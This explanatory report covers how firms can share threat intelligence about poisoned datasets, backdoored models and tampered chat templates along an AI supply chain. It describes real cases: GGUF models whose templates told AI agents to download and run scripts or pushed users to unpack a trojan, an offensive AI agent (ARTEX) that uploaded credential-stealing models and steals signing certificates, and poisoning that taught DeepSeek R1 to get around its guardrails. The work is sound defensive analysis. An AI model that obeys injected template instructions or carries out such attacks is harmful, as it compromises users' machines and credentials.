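# Sharing AI threat intelligence privately across a supply chain

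## What are AI supply-chain threats, and what is threat intelligence about them?

An AI supply chain is the set of firms and services that handle the data, models and software in an AI product before it reaches its user. An attacker who corrupts something early in the chain, such as a dataset or a downloadable model, can harm many firms that have never heard of the source. Threat intelligence is information about attacks and attackers that helps others detect or prevent them. Firms have shared such information about ordinary cyberattacks for years. Sharing it about AI raises a confidentiality problem, because a firm that finds a poisoned dataset can hardly warn others without revealing something about its own business.

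### From dataset to user

Few firms now build an AI product alone. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation develops a large language model, the app's maker adapts it, and two unrelated hospitals provide the data for the adaptation. The app therefore involves four organisations, not counting computing services. For the industry as a whole, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, started from 36 large model providers, searched public documents dating from November 2022 to October 2026, and found links among about 9,700 organisations. This count omits private deals and drops to about 4,500 if organisations that rarely appear are excluded, so it gives only a rough idea of scale.

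Cen and colleagues call an organisation *upstream* of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, and they call the recipient *downstream*. Many firms are upstream of some partners and downstream of others. A simplified chain has six stages, and what a firm can inspect varies considerably between them.

A dataset supplier collects, cleans and labels examples (text, images, recordings) and passes them on as files. It could in principle inspect everything it sells, but much of the material comes from websites or paid contributors it cannot vouch for.

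The base-model developer trains a general-purpose model on a large amount of such data. It then either passes on the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine the model's behaviour, or sells access to the model over the internet. The developer holds the training data but has too much of it to inspect. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of training text.

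If the developer releases the weights, it usually does so through a model repository, a public site such as Hugging Face where anyone can download models. The repository distributes the weights with configuration files and code. It can scan these files for malicious software, but it does not normally have the training data.

A fine-tuning firm trains the base model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes this step as co-creation, in which the upstream provider contributes the base model and the computing infrastructure for fine-tuning, and the downstream firm contributes data and expertise from its own field. The downstream firm can examine its own data and test the tuned model's behaviour, but it mostly has to trust the provider about what went into the base model.

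The product maker builds an application around the tuned model and can test its outputs. The user gets only the answers. People and firms that use AI services, paid or free, often have limited visibility into upstream processes, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025).

### Poisoning, backdoors and tampering

*Data poisoning* means planting examples in training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Vassilev and colleagues describe a cheap way to do it. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses. An attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their pages, so everyone who later downloads the dataset also gets the attacker's text.

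An attacker may not need much poisoned training data. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite experiments by researchers at the AI company Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to corrupt models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models apparently do not dilute the poison, as one would expect given that they train on more text. The largest commercial models have well over 13 billion parameters, so applying the result to them is an extrapolation.

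A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) gives the standard example, taken from a 2017 experiment, of an image classifier that recognises stop signs correctly but labels one a speed-limit sign if it has a yellow square on it. Poisoned data is a common way to create a backdoor, but an attacker who merely swaps the labels on some examples can instead make the model worse at everything, which its owner will probably notice. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model passes ordinary tests. The testers do not know the trigger, and a competent attacker picks one that almost never occurs by chance.

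*Model tampering* is an unauthorised change to a finished model or to the files shipped with it. Banerjee and Aarne describe a model swap, in which the attacker trains a poisoned model separately and substitutes its weights for the genuine ones. Attackers can also tamper with a model without changing its weights. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) changed what users received from fifteen language and vision-language models by altering only the wrapper code and configuration files around them. They point out that firms routinely verify weights, but that these accompanying files have weak protection. Researchers have also repeatedly found malicious models outside the laboratory, on Hugging Face.

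(The vocabulary is not uniform. NIST's taxonomy has a category of "model poisoning", which takes in both interference with the training process and the supply of maliciously built models, and it treats "trojan" as more or less a synonym for a backdoor's trigger pattern.)

How a firm can protect itself depends on whether someone changed the model before or after the developer finished it. A simple check can detect later changes. The developer publishes a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the file, and the customer computes it again on the copy that arrived. If the two differ, someone has altered the file. The same check catches replaced web pages in a dataset, provided that the publisher took the fingerprints while the pages were still clean. It can't detect poison that was already there when the developer trained the model, because the fault is in what the model learned and the file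 is still the one the developer meant to ship.

### Why an early fault reaches so many firms

In the network that Cen and colleagues describe, an upstream organisation's conduct affects all its descendants, meaning every organisation it supplies, directly or indirectly, down to the end users. A backdoor in a pre-trained model can survive when the firms in between adapt the model, so they cannot count on fine-tuning to remove it. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors persisted after downstream users fine-tuned pre-trained models, and other work in which backdoors persisted through additional safety training.

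The affected firms also have trouble tracing the fault to its source. A firm generally knows its direct suppliers and sometimes their suppliers, but rarely the whole chain. Hopkins and colleagues model the chain as a graph, with an arrow from each dataset or model to whatever is made from it, and assume that a firm can see back along at most *m* arrows. For example, a product maker with *m* = 1 might buy tuned models from two sellers so that it has a spare. If both sellers trained on the same faulty dataset, both models have the same fault, and the product maker has no way of knowing.

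The firm also cannot recover the missing history by taking the model apart. Hopkins and colleagues compare the components of an AI system to the ingredients of a blended soup, rather than to Lego bricks, which keep their shape and colour when joined. It is hard to tell from the finished model which datasets and earlier models went into it. Banerjee and Aarne write that security tools can flag a malicious change in the code of ordinary software, whereas poisoned training examples may leave no obvious trace in the final AI system. Even a firm that finds the fault may be unable to fix it itself, and may have to change suppliers.

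The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade et al., 2025) classes attacks on model repositories and backdoored dependencies as threats to the ecosystem, which securing an individual model cannot address. Cisco sells security products and benefits if threats seem large, but the point follows from the structure of the supply chain. A firm that has traced a backdoor to its source knows something that most other victims could not discover themselves, or could discover only at great expense.

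### What firms can tell one another

The basic terms come from ordinary cyber security. In *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, also from NIST, Johnson, Badger and colleagues (2016) define threat information as anything that might help an organisation protect itself against a threat or detect an attacker's activities. They reserve "threat intelligence" for information that somebody has analysed or put in context so that others can base decisions on it. Most people use "threat intelligence" for both, and the difference matters little here.

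The smallest useful piece of threat intelligence is an *indicator*, an observable sign of an attack. Johnson and colleagues' examples include a suspicious internet address, the hash of a malicious file and the subject line of a malicious email. AI counterparts would be the hash of a poisoned dataset, the name of the account that uploaded it, or a backdoor's trigger phrase. Software can easily check for indicators, but an attacker can replace many of them in minutes. A description of an attacker's method, such as buying up lapsed domains that appear in public datasets, stays useful longer because the attacker has to find a different method to get around it.

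A *report* is whatever one member of a sharing network sends to the others about an incident. It can contain indicators, a description and evidence, or only part of these, and can be as short as a single hash. Its purpose is for "one organization's detection to become another's prevention", a phrase that Johnson and colleagues credit to the security specialist Tony Sager.

Many of the most useful reports would concern a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not, though definitions vary. Under the European Union's NIS2 Directive on cyber security (2022), an incident compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, and a near miss could have done so but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) focuses instead on harm in the world and counts near misses as one kind of incident, while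 noting that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. If a firm finds a backdoor before anyone has used the trigger, nobody has come to harm, so this is a near miss on the second approach. Under the directive, one could argue that the poison has already compromised the integrity of the firm's data, which would make it an incident. Either way, no outsider has noticed anything, and the firm can easily keep quiet.

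Threat intelligence can be shared along the supply chain or across it. Sharing *along* the chain is between a supplier and a customer, who already have a contract and both want the product to work. Sharing *across* the chain is between competitors. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* mentions two firms that each fine-tune OpenAI's models on their own legal data and sell the result as an assistant for lawyers. A fault in the shared base model could affect both firms, but neither supplies the other, and neither has an ordinary business reason to contact the other.

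When firms share threat intelligence along the chain, a supplier that hears from one customer can alert the rest. The warning then depends on the goodwill of the supplier, which perhaps has the most to lose from spreading it. Sharing across the chain avoids this dependence, either directly or through a sharing centre, which collects reports from members and passes them on.

### Six firms and one bad dataset

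A hypothetical case illustrates the difficulty. A dataset supplier sells a collection of customer-service conversations, some of which came from outside contributors. A fine-tuning firm buys the collection and uses it to adapt a base-model developer's model. It sells the tuned model to product makers A and B, whose assistants answer the customers of online shops. Product maker C, which sells a rival assistant, buys the same conversations and uses them to adapt the same base model itself. The base-model developer has also licensed the conversations for its next model. The fine-tuning firm does not know that product maker C and the base-model developer have acquired them.

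Six weeks after delivery, one of its engineers notices that the tuned model approves any refund without checks if the customer's message contains a certain odd phrase. The base model does not do this. The engineer then finds the phrase in 300 of the purchased conversations, all ending in an approved refund, so the backdoor came from the dataset. There is no sign that anyone has used the backdoor yet.

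| Firm | Its exposure | What it would want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset supplier | Sold the conversations and is still selling them | Which conversations are bad, and which contributor sent them |
| Base-model developer | About to train on them | The hash of the dataset and the trigger phrase, before training starts |
| Product makers A and B | Already run the backdoored model | Since when, how to block the phrase, and when a clean model will arrive |
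| Product maker C | Trained its own model on the same conversations | That there is a problem at all, and what to test for |

The fine-tuning firm has its own list, of things it would rather not disclose:

- **Its customers.** If C learns that A and B run the faulty model, C's sales staff will know whom to ring.
- **Its training recipe.** The choice of dataset, the amount of it and the way of mixing it with other material may have taken months to work out, and a rival could copy them in an afternoon.
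- **Its own lapse.** It shipped the model without searching the data, and for six weeks its customers ran an assistant that would have given money away to anyone who knew the phrase.

It might add its detection methods, since Johnson and colleagues warn that shared logs and scan results can show attackers what a firm is able to detect and lead them to adjust.

The two lists overlap. If A and B learn how long they have been exposed, they also learn how long the fine-tuning firm failed to look. If a warning to C names the dataset, C learns that somebody else in a small market trains on it, and may well guess who. Even the trigger phrase, which reveals little about the finder, is risky to share, because anyone who receives it can use it to collect refunds until A, B and C have all repaired their assistants.

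## What can a firm report about a tampered or poisoned model?

The fine-tuning firm in the refund case could send the others the hash of the dataset, the odd phrase, a test for the backdoor, or only a description of what went wrong. These differ in how long they stay useful and how much they reveal about the firm. A hash identifies only one exact file, so a model's hash stops matching once someone compresses the model or trains it further. A test for bad behaviour can still detect the fault in the new model, but it takes more work to run and usually reveals more about whoever wrote it.

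### Eight kinds of indicator

Compression here means storing a model's weights with fewer digits (also called quantisation) so that the model fits on a smaller machine. The durability entries follow from how each indicator works and are not measurements.

| Indicator | What it detects | After a one-byte change | After fine-tuning or compression | What it can reveal about the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
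| File fingerprint (hash) | An exact copy of a known bad file, under any name | Useless | Useless, because both produce a new file | That it had the file, and for a private sale, that it is a customer |
| Failed signature or provenance check | A change since release, or an unexpected origin | Works | Harmless conversions fail the check too | Who its supplier is |
| Account name | Everything one uploader has published | Works | Works if the firm recorded where the model came from | Little on a public site; in a private dataset, which supplier it uses |
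| Suspicious text in a chat template | Hidden instructions to the model | An exact match fails, a looser rule may work | Works if the new file keeps the template | Little |
| Fingerprints of poisoned training examples | The same examples in another dataset | Fails for the edited example only | Works on stored training data, never on the model | That it holds the dataset |
| Trigger phrase | Poisoned examples, and attempts to use the backdoor | Depends on whether the model reacts to variants | Works as long as the backdoor survives | What kind of product it makes |
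| Behavioural test | The backdoor itself, in any model | Works | Works as long as the backdoor survives | What its product does and how it tests |
| Description of the technique | Other attacks of the same sort | Works | Works | How it found the attack, and what it had failed to check |

Hashes are the easiest indicators to share, but also the easiest to evade. Changing one byte of a file changes its hash, so an attacker can upload a version that no longer matches the shared hash with little effort. Hashes are more useful once a file has spread, because a copy keeps its hash when someone renames it or moves it to another site.

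A *signature* adds proof of who issued the file, and a *provenance* record lists where the file came from and who has processed it. If either check fails, the firm knows it does not have the file the developer released, but the difference may be innocent. Volunteers often upload compressed copies of popular models, and these never match the original developer's signature. A failed check is therefore informative mainly when the firm expected an official file.

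A firm can report the uploader's account name, which covers everything the uploader has published, including files that nobody has examined yet. It can also report a tampered *chat template*. JFrog, a software security company, explains that a chat template defines how a conversation with the model will look. The template is a small program that assembles the model's input text, and an attacker can use it to slip in instructions. Anyone can read a template without running the model, so a recipient can easily verify a report about one.

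For poisoned data, a firm can hash each bad example separately instead of the dataset as a whole. The list then still works if a supplier reshuffles the dataset or merges it with another one. A firm that finds a match knows that its model has seen the poison, and still has to test whether the model learned anything from it. (If the examples are short, a recipient may be able to guess the text behind the hashes.)

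One advantage of trigger phrases over hashes is that the attacker can't change the phrase in models that have already learned it, though they can choose a new one for the next dataset. Other firms can search their training data for the phrase and block it in users' messages. Blocking only makes sense if the phrase is rare in normal use.

A behavioural test might consist of twenty refund requests with the trigger phrase, twenty without it, and the answers that would reveal the backdoor. Product maker C could run the test on its own model, even though the fine-tuning firm has never handled that model. Backdoors can persist through fine-tuning, so the test can remain useful through several rounds of adaptation. A model that passes may still be unsafe, because further training could have changed the exact trigger.

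### Five malicious models on Hugging Face

A case from November 2026 shows several of these indicators in use. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts, with a total of 2,428 downloads by the next day. The "2400+ Victims" in the title is an exaggeration, because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and nobody knows how many machines the attackers infected.

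All five models were in GGUF, a common file format for running language models on one's own computer. According to Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026), a Japanese account of the case, Malspark's software read only the beginnings and ends of the GGUF files instead of downloading them whole. It analysed 572,184 chat templates without executing them. Malspark then checked the suspicious ones by hand and discarded repositories that researchers had set up for security tests, which left the five models.

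An account named Mir2k had published two of the models, each with a Windows trojan attached to the end of the file, after the weights. Programs that load GGUF models read only the parts that the file's header points to, so they skipped the trojan and the models worked normally. Mir2k uploaded the models on 22 and 24 November with clean templates, so at first nothing could start the trojan. On 26 November, Mir2k rewrote the templates so that the models opened every answer with a command. A user who ran the command would unpack the trojan, which could steal passwords saved in the browser, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, adds that Mir2k rewrote the templates twice that day, about nine hours apart.

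The other account, timdedid, had published three identical copies of one small model. If a user's message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction for any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. Malspark could not obtain the script, so its purpose is unknown. Blocking the trigger phrase would have been a poor defense here because a large share of ordinary questions contain it.

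Düzgün found all five models online on 27 November, and some later summaries repeat this without mentioning the takedown. Faisal, writing on 28 November, reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five, so the takedown probably happened on the 27th or 28th. Faisal's headline gives 2,428 downloads before the takedown, but the article cites a check on the 28th that put the total at 2,807. Downloads had risen quickly from the 1,502 that Local Model Watch gives for the time of the scan, and nearly all of the increase over the following day came from the two Mir2k models.

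The takedown also missed a copy. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), from the German AI site KIberblick, reports that one of the timdedid models was still available on 29 November from Ollama, another site that distributes models, and had 173 downloads. The hash in Ollama's listing was identical to the one in Malspark's analysis, so KIberblick could identify the model without downloading it.

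### What a firm with the file could have checked

A firm that downloaded a Mir2k model on 25 November would have a copy with the trojan but not the trigger, as would anyone who downloaded one that early, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Hugging Face's takedown did not remove copies from users' machines, so the firm would have had to find its copies itself.

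The repository names would have helped only if the firm had recorded where its models came from, and even then someone would have had to search servers, caches and internal collections. With hashes of the model files, the firm could have found renamed copies. But a GGUF file contains its template, so each rewrite of the template changed the file's hash. After two rewrites there were at least three versions of each Mir2k file, and a list of only the armed versions would have missed this firm's copy. ThreatRoundup also gives the trojan's hash, which matches the trojan when it is a separate file but not when it is embedded in the model.

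A check of the file's structure would have detected all the versions, because a model does not need any data after the last block of weights in a GGUF file. Malspark released a free tool, gguf-radar, that looks for such data and for suspicious templates. According to Düzgün, antivirus programs did not detect the compressed copy of the trojan. KIberblick had not tested the tool and advised readers to look at the code before using it, since the project was only two days old. This was sensible, because an unfamiliar tool adds another risk to the supply chain. Düzgün's laboratory tests also found other places in a GGUF file where an attacker could hide data, so checking the end of the file is not enough.

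After finding the file, the firm would have wanted to know whether anyone had run the command. The useful indicators for this were traces on the computer: a program named *d.exe* in the Windows temporary folder and a folder named *ollie*. The timdedid attack would have left a script named *payload.ps1*. KIberblick warns that finding none of these does not prove that nothing happened.

The models' advertising would have been a poor indicator of an attack. All five promised uncensored answers, but *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) counts more than 6,500 models with such labels on the site in July.

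Malspark revealed nothing about its own business by publishing all this, because it had found the models on a public site. A firm that discovered the *ollie* folder on an employee's laptop could share the same file names and hashes at little risk. It would reveal much more if it added when the infection began, how many machines were affected and what was on them.

### An AI agent with thirteen repositories

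JFrog reported a different attack on Hugging Face on 24 November, two days before Malspark's scan. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a new account published what looked like a tuned version of the Llama model. The files contained a program for stealing passwords and keys, which ran if someone loaded the model with a setting that lets the model run its own code. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine that had made it. The data it sent back to Hugging Face exposed ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive hacking, and included the agent's access key and database password.

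The attacker then renamed the account and tried again about five hours after the first attempt. This second model contained no weights, and Hugging Face did not flag it. By the end of the day the site had taken down all 13 of the attacker's repositories. JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

So the account name was out of date within hours. The account's internal ID number was a better indicator because it stayed the same, though it would not have helped against a second account. An AI agent can presumably open accounts and upload variants faster than firms can circulate lists of them. Refusing to run code that comes with a model would have blocked the second model under any name. It would also have blocked the first model's main attack route. The first model had two other routes, which up-to-date software mostly blocks by default.

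The second model searched for folders and settings that seem to belong to one platform for running models. If that platform's operator had reported the attack anonymously, the sample would still have pointed to the operator.

Ofonagoro (2026), in *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates*, reports that criminals use ARTEX agents to steal the certificates that software makers use to sign their products. Someone with a stolen certificate can sign a malicious file that will pass the customer's signature check, so a valid signature doesn't prove that a file came from the software maker.

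Chang and colleagues offer a shared vocabulary for describing techniques. They sort attacks on AI into 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, and give the techniques code numbers that firms could use in reports. They do not count the specific instructions and tools that attackers use, because these are too numerous and change too fast. Hugging Face gave a fuller description after AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) covers the two ways the intruder got in, how it moved through the network, and examples of the commands.

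The drawback is that someone must turn a description into a check. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) described poisoned chat templates sixteen months before the Malspark case, and *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) reported tests on 18 models and four of the programs that run them. Mir2k and timdedid still used the method on the largest public model repository.

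### When there is no bad file

Malspark's scan covered templates and leftover bytes, not what the models had learned, so it could not have found a backdoor that came from poisoned training data. Its count of five leaves out any such backdoors.

In the refund case, product makers A and B would find that their model's hash matches the fine-tuning firm's. Product maker C's model is a different file from a different firm, and no hash or account name connects it to theirs. But both models react to the same phrase and were trained on the same 300 conversations. Malspark could read timdedid's trigger in the template, but nobody can read a learned trigger in a file of weights.

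Banerjee and Aarne describe a similar real case. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text taught the model a way around its safety guardrails. A customer's hash check would again have passed, so the useful things to report were the text, the repositories and the model's behaviour.

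Suppose product maker A notices a strange refund before the fine-tuning firm does. A has only one conversation to go on, and language models make mistakes even when nobody has tampered with them, so it is hard for A to suspect the phrase. Once A does, confirming the suspicion is easy. If the assistant wrongly approves one ordinary request in a hundred, five wrongful approvals in five attempts with the phrase would happen by chance about once in ten billion trials. But A still cannot tell from the finished model alone which supplier introduced the fault, and may accuse the wrong one.

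Searching the training data without a lead is no easier. In Anthropic's experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough. If a dataset of ten million documents contains that many, someone who reads 10,000 at random has about a 22 per cent chance of finding even one, and may not recognise it. A simple text search for the trigger phrase finds them all, so the phrase is valuable to the other firms despite the risk of sharing it. Larger models may be more vulnerable to small amounts of poison. Banerjee and Aarne cite a study of 24 frontier models in which the larger ones learned malicious behaviour from such amounts more quickly.

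An attacker can also require several triggers at once. In Banerjee and Aarne's hypothetical scenario, a poisoned coding assistant inserts security flaws only if it detects both an American codebase and a second sign, such as a particular company's name. The developer's tests never include that name, so the assistant passes them. Other firms trying to confirm a report would also find nothing unless their tests included the name, which might well be the reporting firm's own.

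### Poison that works only in combination

*Conjunctive poisoning*, an attack that Arif and colleagues ran on fifteen models, combines features of malware and backdoors. It uses two of the files that accompany the model's weights and works only if both are in place. One is the wrapper, code that prepares the user's question and formats the answer. The other is a settings file that the wrapper reads.

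The wrapper contains an inconspicuous marker. The settings file stores a fingerprint of the marker, made with a secret key, and a fingerprint of the whole wrapper. Each time the wrapper runs, it recomputes both fingerprints. If both match the stored ones, it alters the model's answer, for example by adding text at the front. Otherwise, the user gets the normal answer.

To see what the combination adds, Arif and colleagues compared four versions: both files clean, a readable trigger in the settings file alone, a trigger in the wrapper alone, and the full combination. All three attacks changed the output. Someone who inspected the right file could easily spot either single-file attack, but in the combined version neither file contained a readable trigger.

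The experiment probably overstates the danger to an ordinary firm. The secret key is in neither file, so the attacker also has to get it into the system where the wrapper runs, and an attacker with that much access may have simpler options. The attack can change only what happens to an answer after the model produces it. Arif and colleagues class their attack as undetectable by offline inspection, but data poisoning and model backdoors as detectable. Classing those two as detectable seems optimistic for a firm that doesn't have the training data, and it fits poorly with Banerjee and Aarne's view that poison may leave no obvious trace.

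A firm has to report the wrapper and the settings file together, because either one alone looks harmless and recipients may reasonably dismiss it. An ordinary hash of the wrapper also stops matching once someone tidies the code, while the attack keeps working because it strips out comments and standardizes the spacing before computing the wrapper's fingerprint.

Defenders could use this method too, hashing the wrapper after the same clean-up. Cosmetic edits would then not change the hash, and any edit large enough to change it would also disable that copy of the attack. The attacker could still release a new pair of files, and the firms would then need a new hash.

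## How do existing cyber threat-sharing networks work, and how well?

Suppose the fine-tuning firm reports the refund backdoor by sending the dataset's hash, the trigger phrase and a short description. Firms share information about ordinary cyberattacks mainly through a sharing centre, directly with one another, or through a government feed. Each route can deliver a report quickly, but the information members receive is often late, duplicated or hard to interpret, and a few contributors supply most of it. These findings all come from studies of ordinary cyber security, none of which measured how many attacks sharing prevented.

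### One report, three routes

A *sharing centre* usually serves one industry, such as banking or energy. The fine-tuning firm would send its report to the centre, whose analysts might ask questions, compare it with other reports and remove the firm's name. They would then send it to the other members by email, website or data feed. The centre knows who found the backdoor but doesn't have to tell the members.

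Sharing centres organised by industry are poorly suited to a supply chain that spans several industries. The refund backdoor involves a dataset supplier, several AI firms and a number of online shops, but a centre for retailers would probably reach only the shops. Product maker C and the base-model developer would get the report only if they belonged to the same centre as the fine-tuning firm.

Members give mixed accounts of threat-sharing communities. In *A different cup of TI?*, Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 14 security professionals in the Netherlands and Japan whose organisations also buy threat intelligence from commercial vendors. A team leader at an oil and gas company quite often heard things from other companies in the sector before hearing them from paid vendors. A bank analyst said that colleagues at other banks have little time and will post only a few indicators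 or a small write-up. Another complaint was that one trusted community sent so many emails that recipients tended to ignore them.

*MISP* is free software for exchanging threat intelligence directly, and each organisation can run its own server. The fine-tuning firm would create an *event* for the incident and add the hash and the phrase as *attributes*. It would then choose who may receive the event: a named group, the organisations on its own server, or those on connected servers as well. The receiving servers compare the attributes with what their owners have already stored and flag any match. If product maker C had stored the hashes of the datasets it bought, its server would flag the bad one before anyone had read the report.

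Nobody has to check an event before it goes out, and it normally carries the name of the organisation that created it. The name helps recipients decide whether to believe the report, but it would also reveal the fine-tuning firm's lapse to a competitor. The firm can't take back copies that other servers have already fetched. *Privacy-Preserving Correlation of Cross-Organizational Cyber Threat Intelligence with Private Graph Intersections*, by Preuveneers and Joosen, identifies finding the relevant items in vast feeds as the main difficulty for recipients. It cites a survey of 152 security professionals in which information quality and trust in the platform were crucial to a platform's success.

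*Automated Indicator Sharing* (AIS) is a free feed that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has run since 2016. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the inspector general of CISA's parent department, describes the process. A participant's software sends threat indicators in a machine-readable format. CISA's software checks them for personal data, passes anything doubtful to a human reviewer, and shares the rest in real time. CISA removes the participant's identity, which it may reveal to other federal bodies only with the participant's consent. It also adds a score that recipients can use to filter indicators. One collection of indicators is open to all participants, another to federal agencies, and a third to organisations that have signed a further agreement.

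AIS would let the fine-tuning firm share its report quickly and anonymously. But the report would arrive among millions of indicators about ordinary malware, and recipients would have nobody to ask what a "refund phrase" was.

There is little evidence on which of these designs works best. According to the news site MeriTalk, Congress's audit office has asked CISA to assess whether the government's current mix of centralised and federated sharing is the right one. The Department of Homeland Security at first agreed only to look into whether this was feasible.

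### A network built around a customer

The US Defense Department's programme for its contractors, the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Program, comes closer to a supply-chain network. According to Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), the department's Cyber Crime Center is the programme's hub. It analyses threat information and distributes the results to the department, other agencies and private firms. Contractors have an unclassified portal, and the department sends special reports to firms affected by a particular set of indicators.

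Contractors compete for the same work and have little reason to warn one another, but their shared customer wants all of their products to be safe and can pass a warning from one to the rest. A customer at the end of the chain also has little reputation to protect, unlike a supplier that passes on warnings. But because the customer decides on a contractor's next contract, the contractor is probably more reluctant to report a lapse to it than to any other organisation.

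The AI equivalent would be a very large buyer, such as a government or a chain of hospitals, that collects reports from everyone who sells it AI products, though it would see only the firms in its own supply chain. The inspectors general give no figures on what the defence programme achieves, so its results can't be used to judge whether such a buyer should copy it.

### Formats and labels

Networks need a common format so that software can read their reports, and this is usually *STIX* (Structured Threat Information eXpression). The Department of Homeland Security developed STIX with MITRE, a non-profit research organisation (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024, *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*). A STIX file consists of *objects*, such as an indicator, a piece of malware, an attacker or a relationship between two of these. Each object has attributes, such as a name, a description and a date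 from which it is valid.

In the refund case, an indicator object would hold the dataset's hash, a second object would describe the technique of planting examples in purchased data, and a relationship object would link the two. The trigger phrase is harder to represent because STIX 2.1 has standard ways to describe files, internet addresses and user accounts, but not a phrase typed to an AI model. The firm could put the phrase in a free-text description, which other firms' software would probably ignore, or define an extension that the other firms would have to adopt.

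*TAXII* (Trusted Automated eXchange of Intelligence Information) is a protocol for moving STIX files between computers over an ordinary encrypted web connection. A member can fetch objects from a stored *collection* or subscribe to a *channel*, which sends out new objects as they arrive. A TAXII server cannot offer both STIX 1, which dates from 2012, and STIX 2, which replaced it in 2017. This is a nuisance because many providers still share the old version.

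Many firms use neither. *Proactively Detecting Threats* (2026) attributes patchy adoption to the complexity of the specifications, and cites a 2023 survey in which 69 per cent of threat intelligence teams relied on news and media sources. CISA officials told DHS OIG that security vendors supported the latest versions inconsistently, so agencies had trouble loading shared indicators into their own tools. Researchers are trying to work around the problem by automatically extracting STIX objects from written reports, as in *From Text to Actionable Intelligence* (2025). This would suit AI incidents, which people mostly describe in prose for now.

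The *Traffic Light Protocol* is a set of labels for who may see a report:

| Label | Who may see the report |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individual people who received it |
| AMBER+STRICT | Those in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | The same, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

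If the fine-tuning firm labelled its report AMBER, product makers A and B could warn the online shops. Under AMBER+STRICT they could not, and the shops would keep paying refunds to anyone with the phrase until A and B fixed their assistants. Under GREEN, everyone in the community would have the phrase, including anyone who might be tempted to exploit it.

The labels are a convention, and no software stops a recipient from forwarding a RED report. A Packt handbook describes the protocol as one for humans, not especially suited to automated exchange. AIS keeps the sender's label on what it distributes, but CISA can only expect federal recipients to honour it. A sharing centre can expel a member who breaks the rules if it can identify that member. The labels also cover only who may see a report, not what they may do with it, so C's sales staff could use a properly shared report to approach A's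 customers without breaking the protocol.

### The decline and rebound of AIS

AIS has the longest public record of any of these networks. The figures in the table come from DHS OIG, and the indicators include some *defensive measures*, which are ways to detect or block an attack.

| Year | Participants | Indicators shared (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 |
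| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 |

According to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, the inspector general's 2024 audit found that the number of indicators shared through AIS fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency stopped sharing. The agency had unspecified security concerns about moving information from its own system to AIS. CISA had no strategy for recruiting contributors and stopped promoting AIS in May 2022 without explanation. At least one major organisation discovered the service only through its own research.

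The rebound in 2024 also came from a single participant. A private security platform joined in March and began to pass on indicators from its customers, supplying 89 per cent of the public collection and 83 per cent of the federal one. Each share is about 4.4 million indicators, so these are probably the same ones counted twice. Without the platform, the 2024 total would have been roughly 1.5 million, which is more than in 2023 but not ten times as many.

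So the volume of sharing has depended little on the number of participants. Between 2020 and 2021, half of the participants left, but the volume fell by less than a fifth. The following year, one agency left and most of the remaining volume was lost. The current dependence on one platform is perhaps less worrying than it looks, since many firms contribute through it, but AIS would lose all of them at once if the platform withdrew.

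AIS is not unusual in this. Two of the ten public sources that Jin and colleagues studied supplied about 80 per cent of the STIX objects, and one of the two stopped sharing in June 2022. *Sharing Is Caring*, by Jesus, Bains and Chang, describes feed production as small-scale, secretive and nearly always done by specialised businesses with a commercial interest in not sharing quickly in public.

Free-riding only partly explains why organizations don't share information. CISA officials reported that some federal agencies did not want to spend staff time preparing information for outsiders, while others thought they could not produce anything unique enough to be worth sharing.

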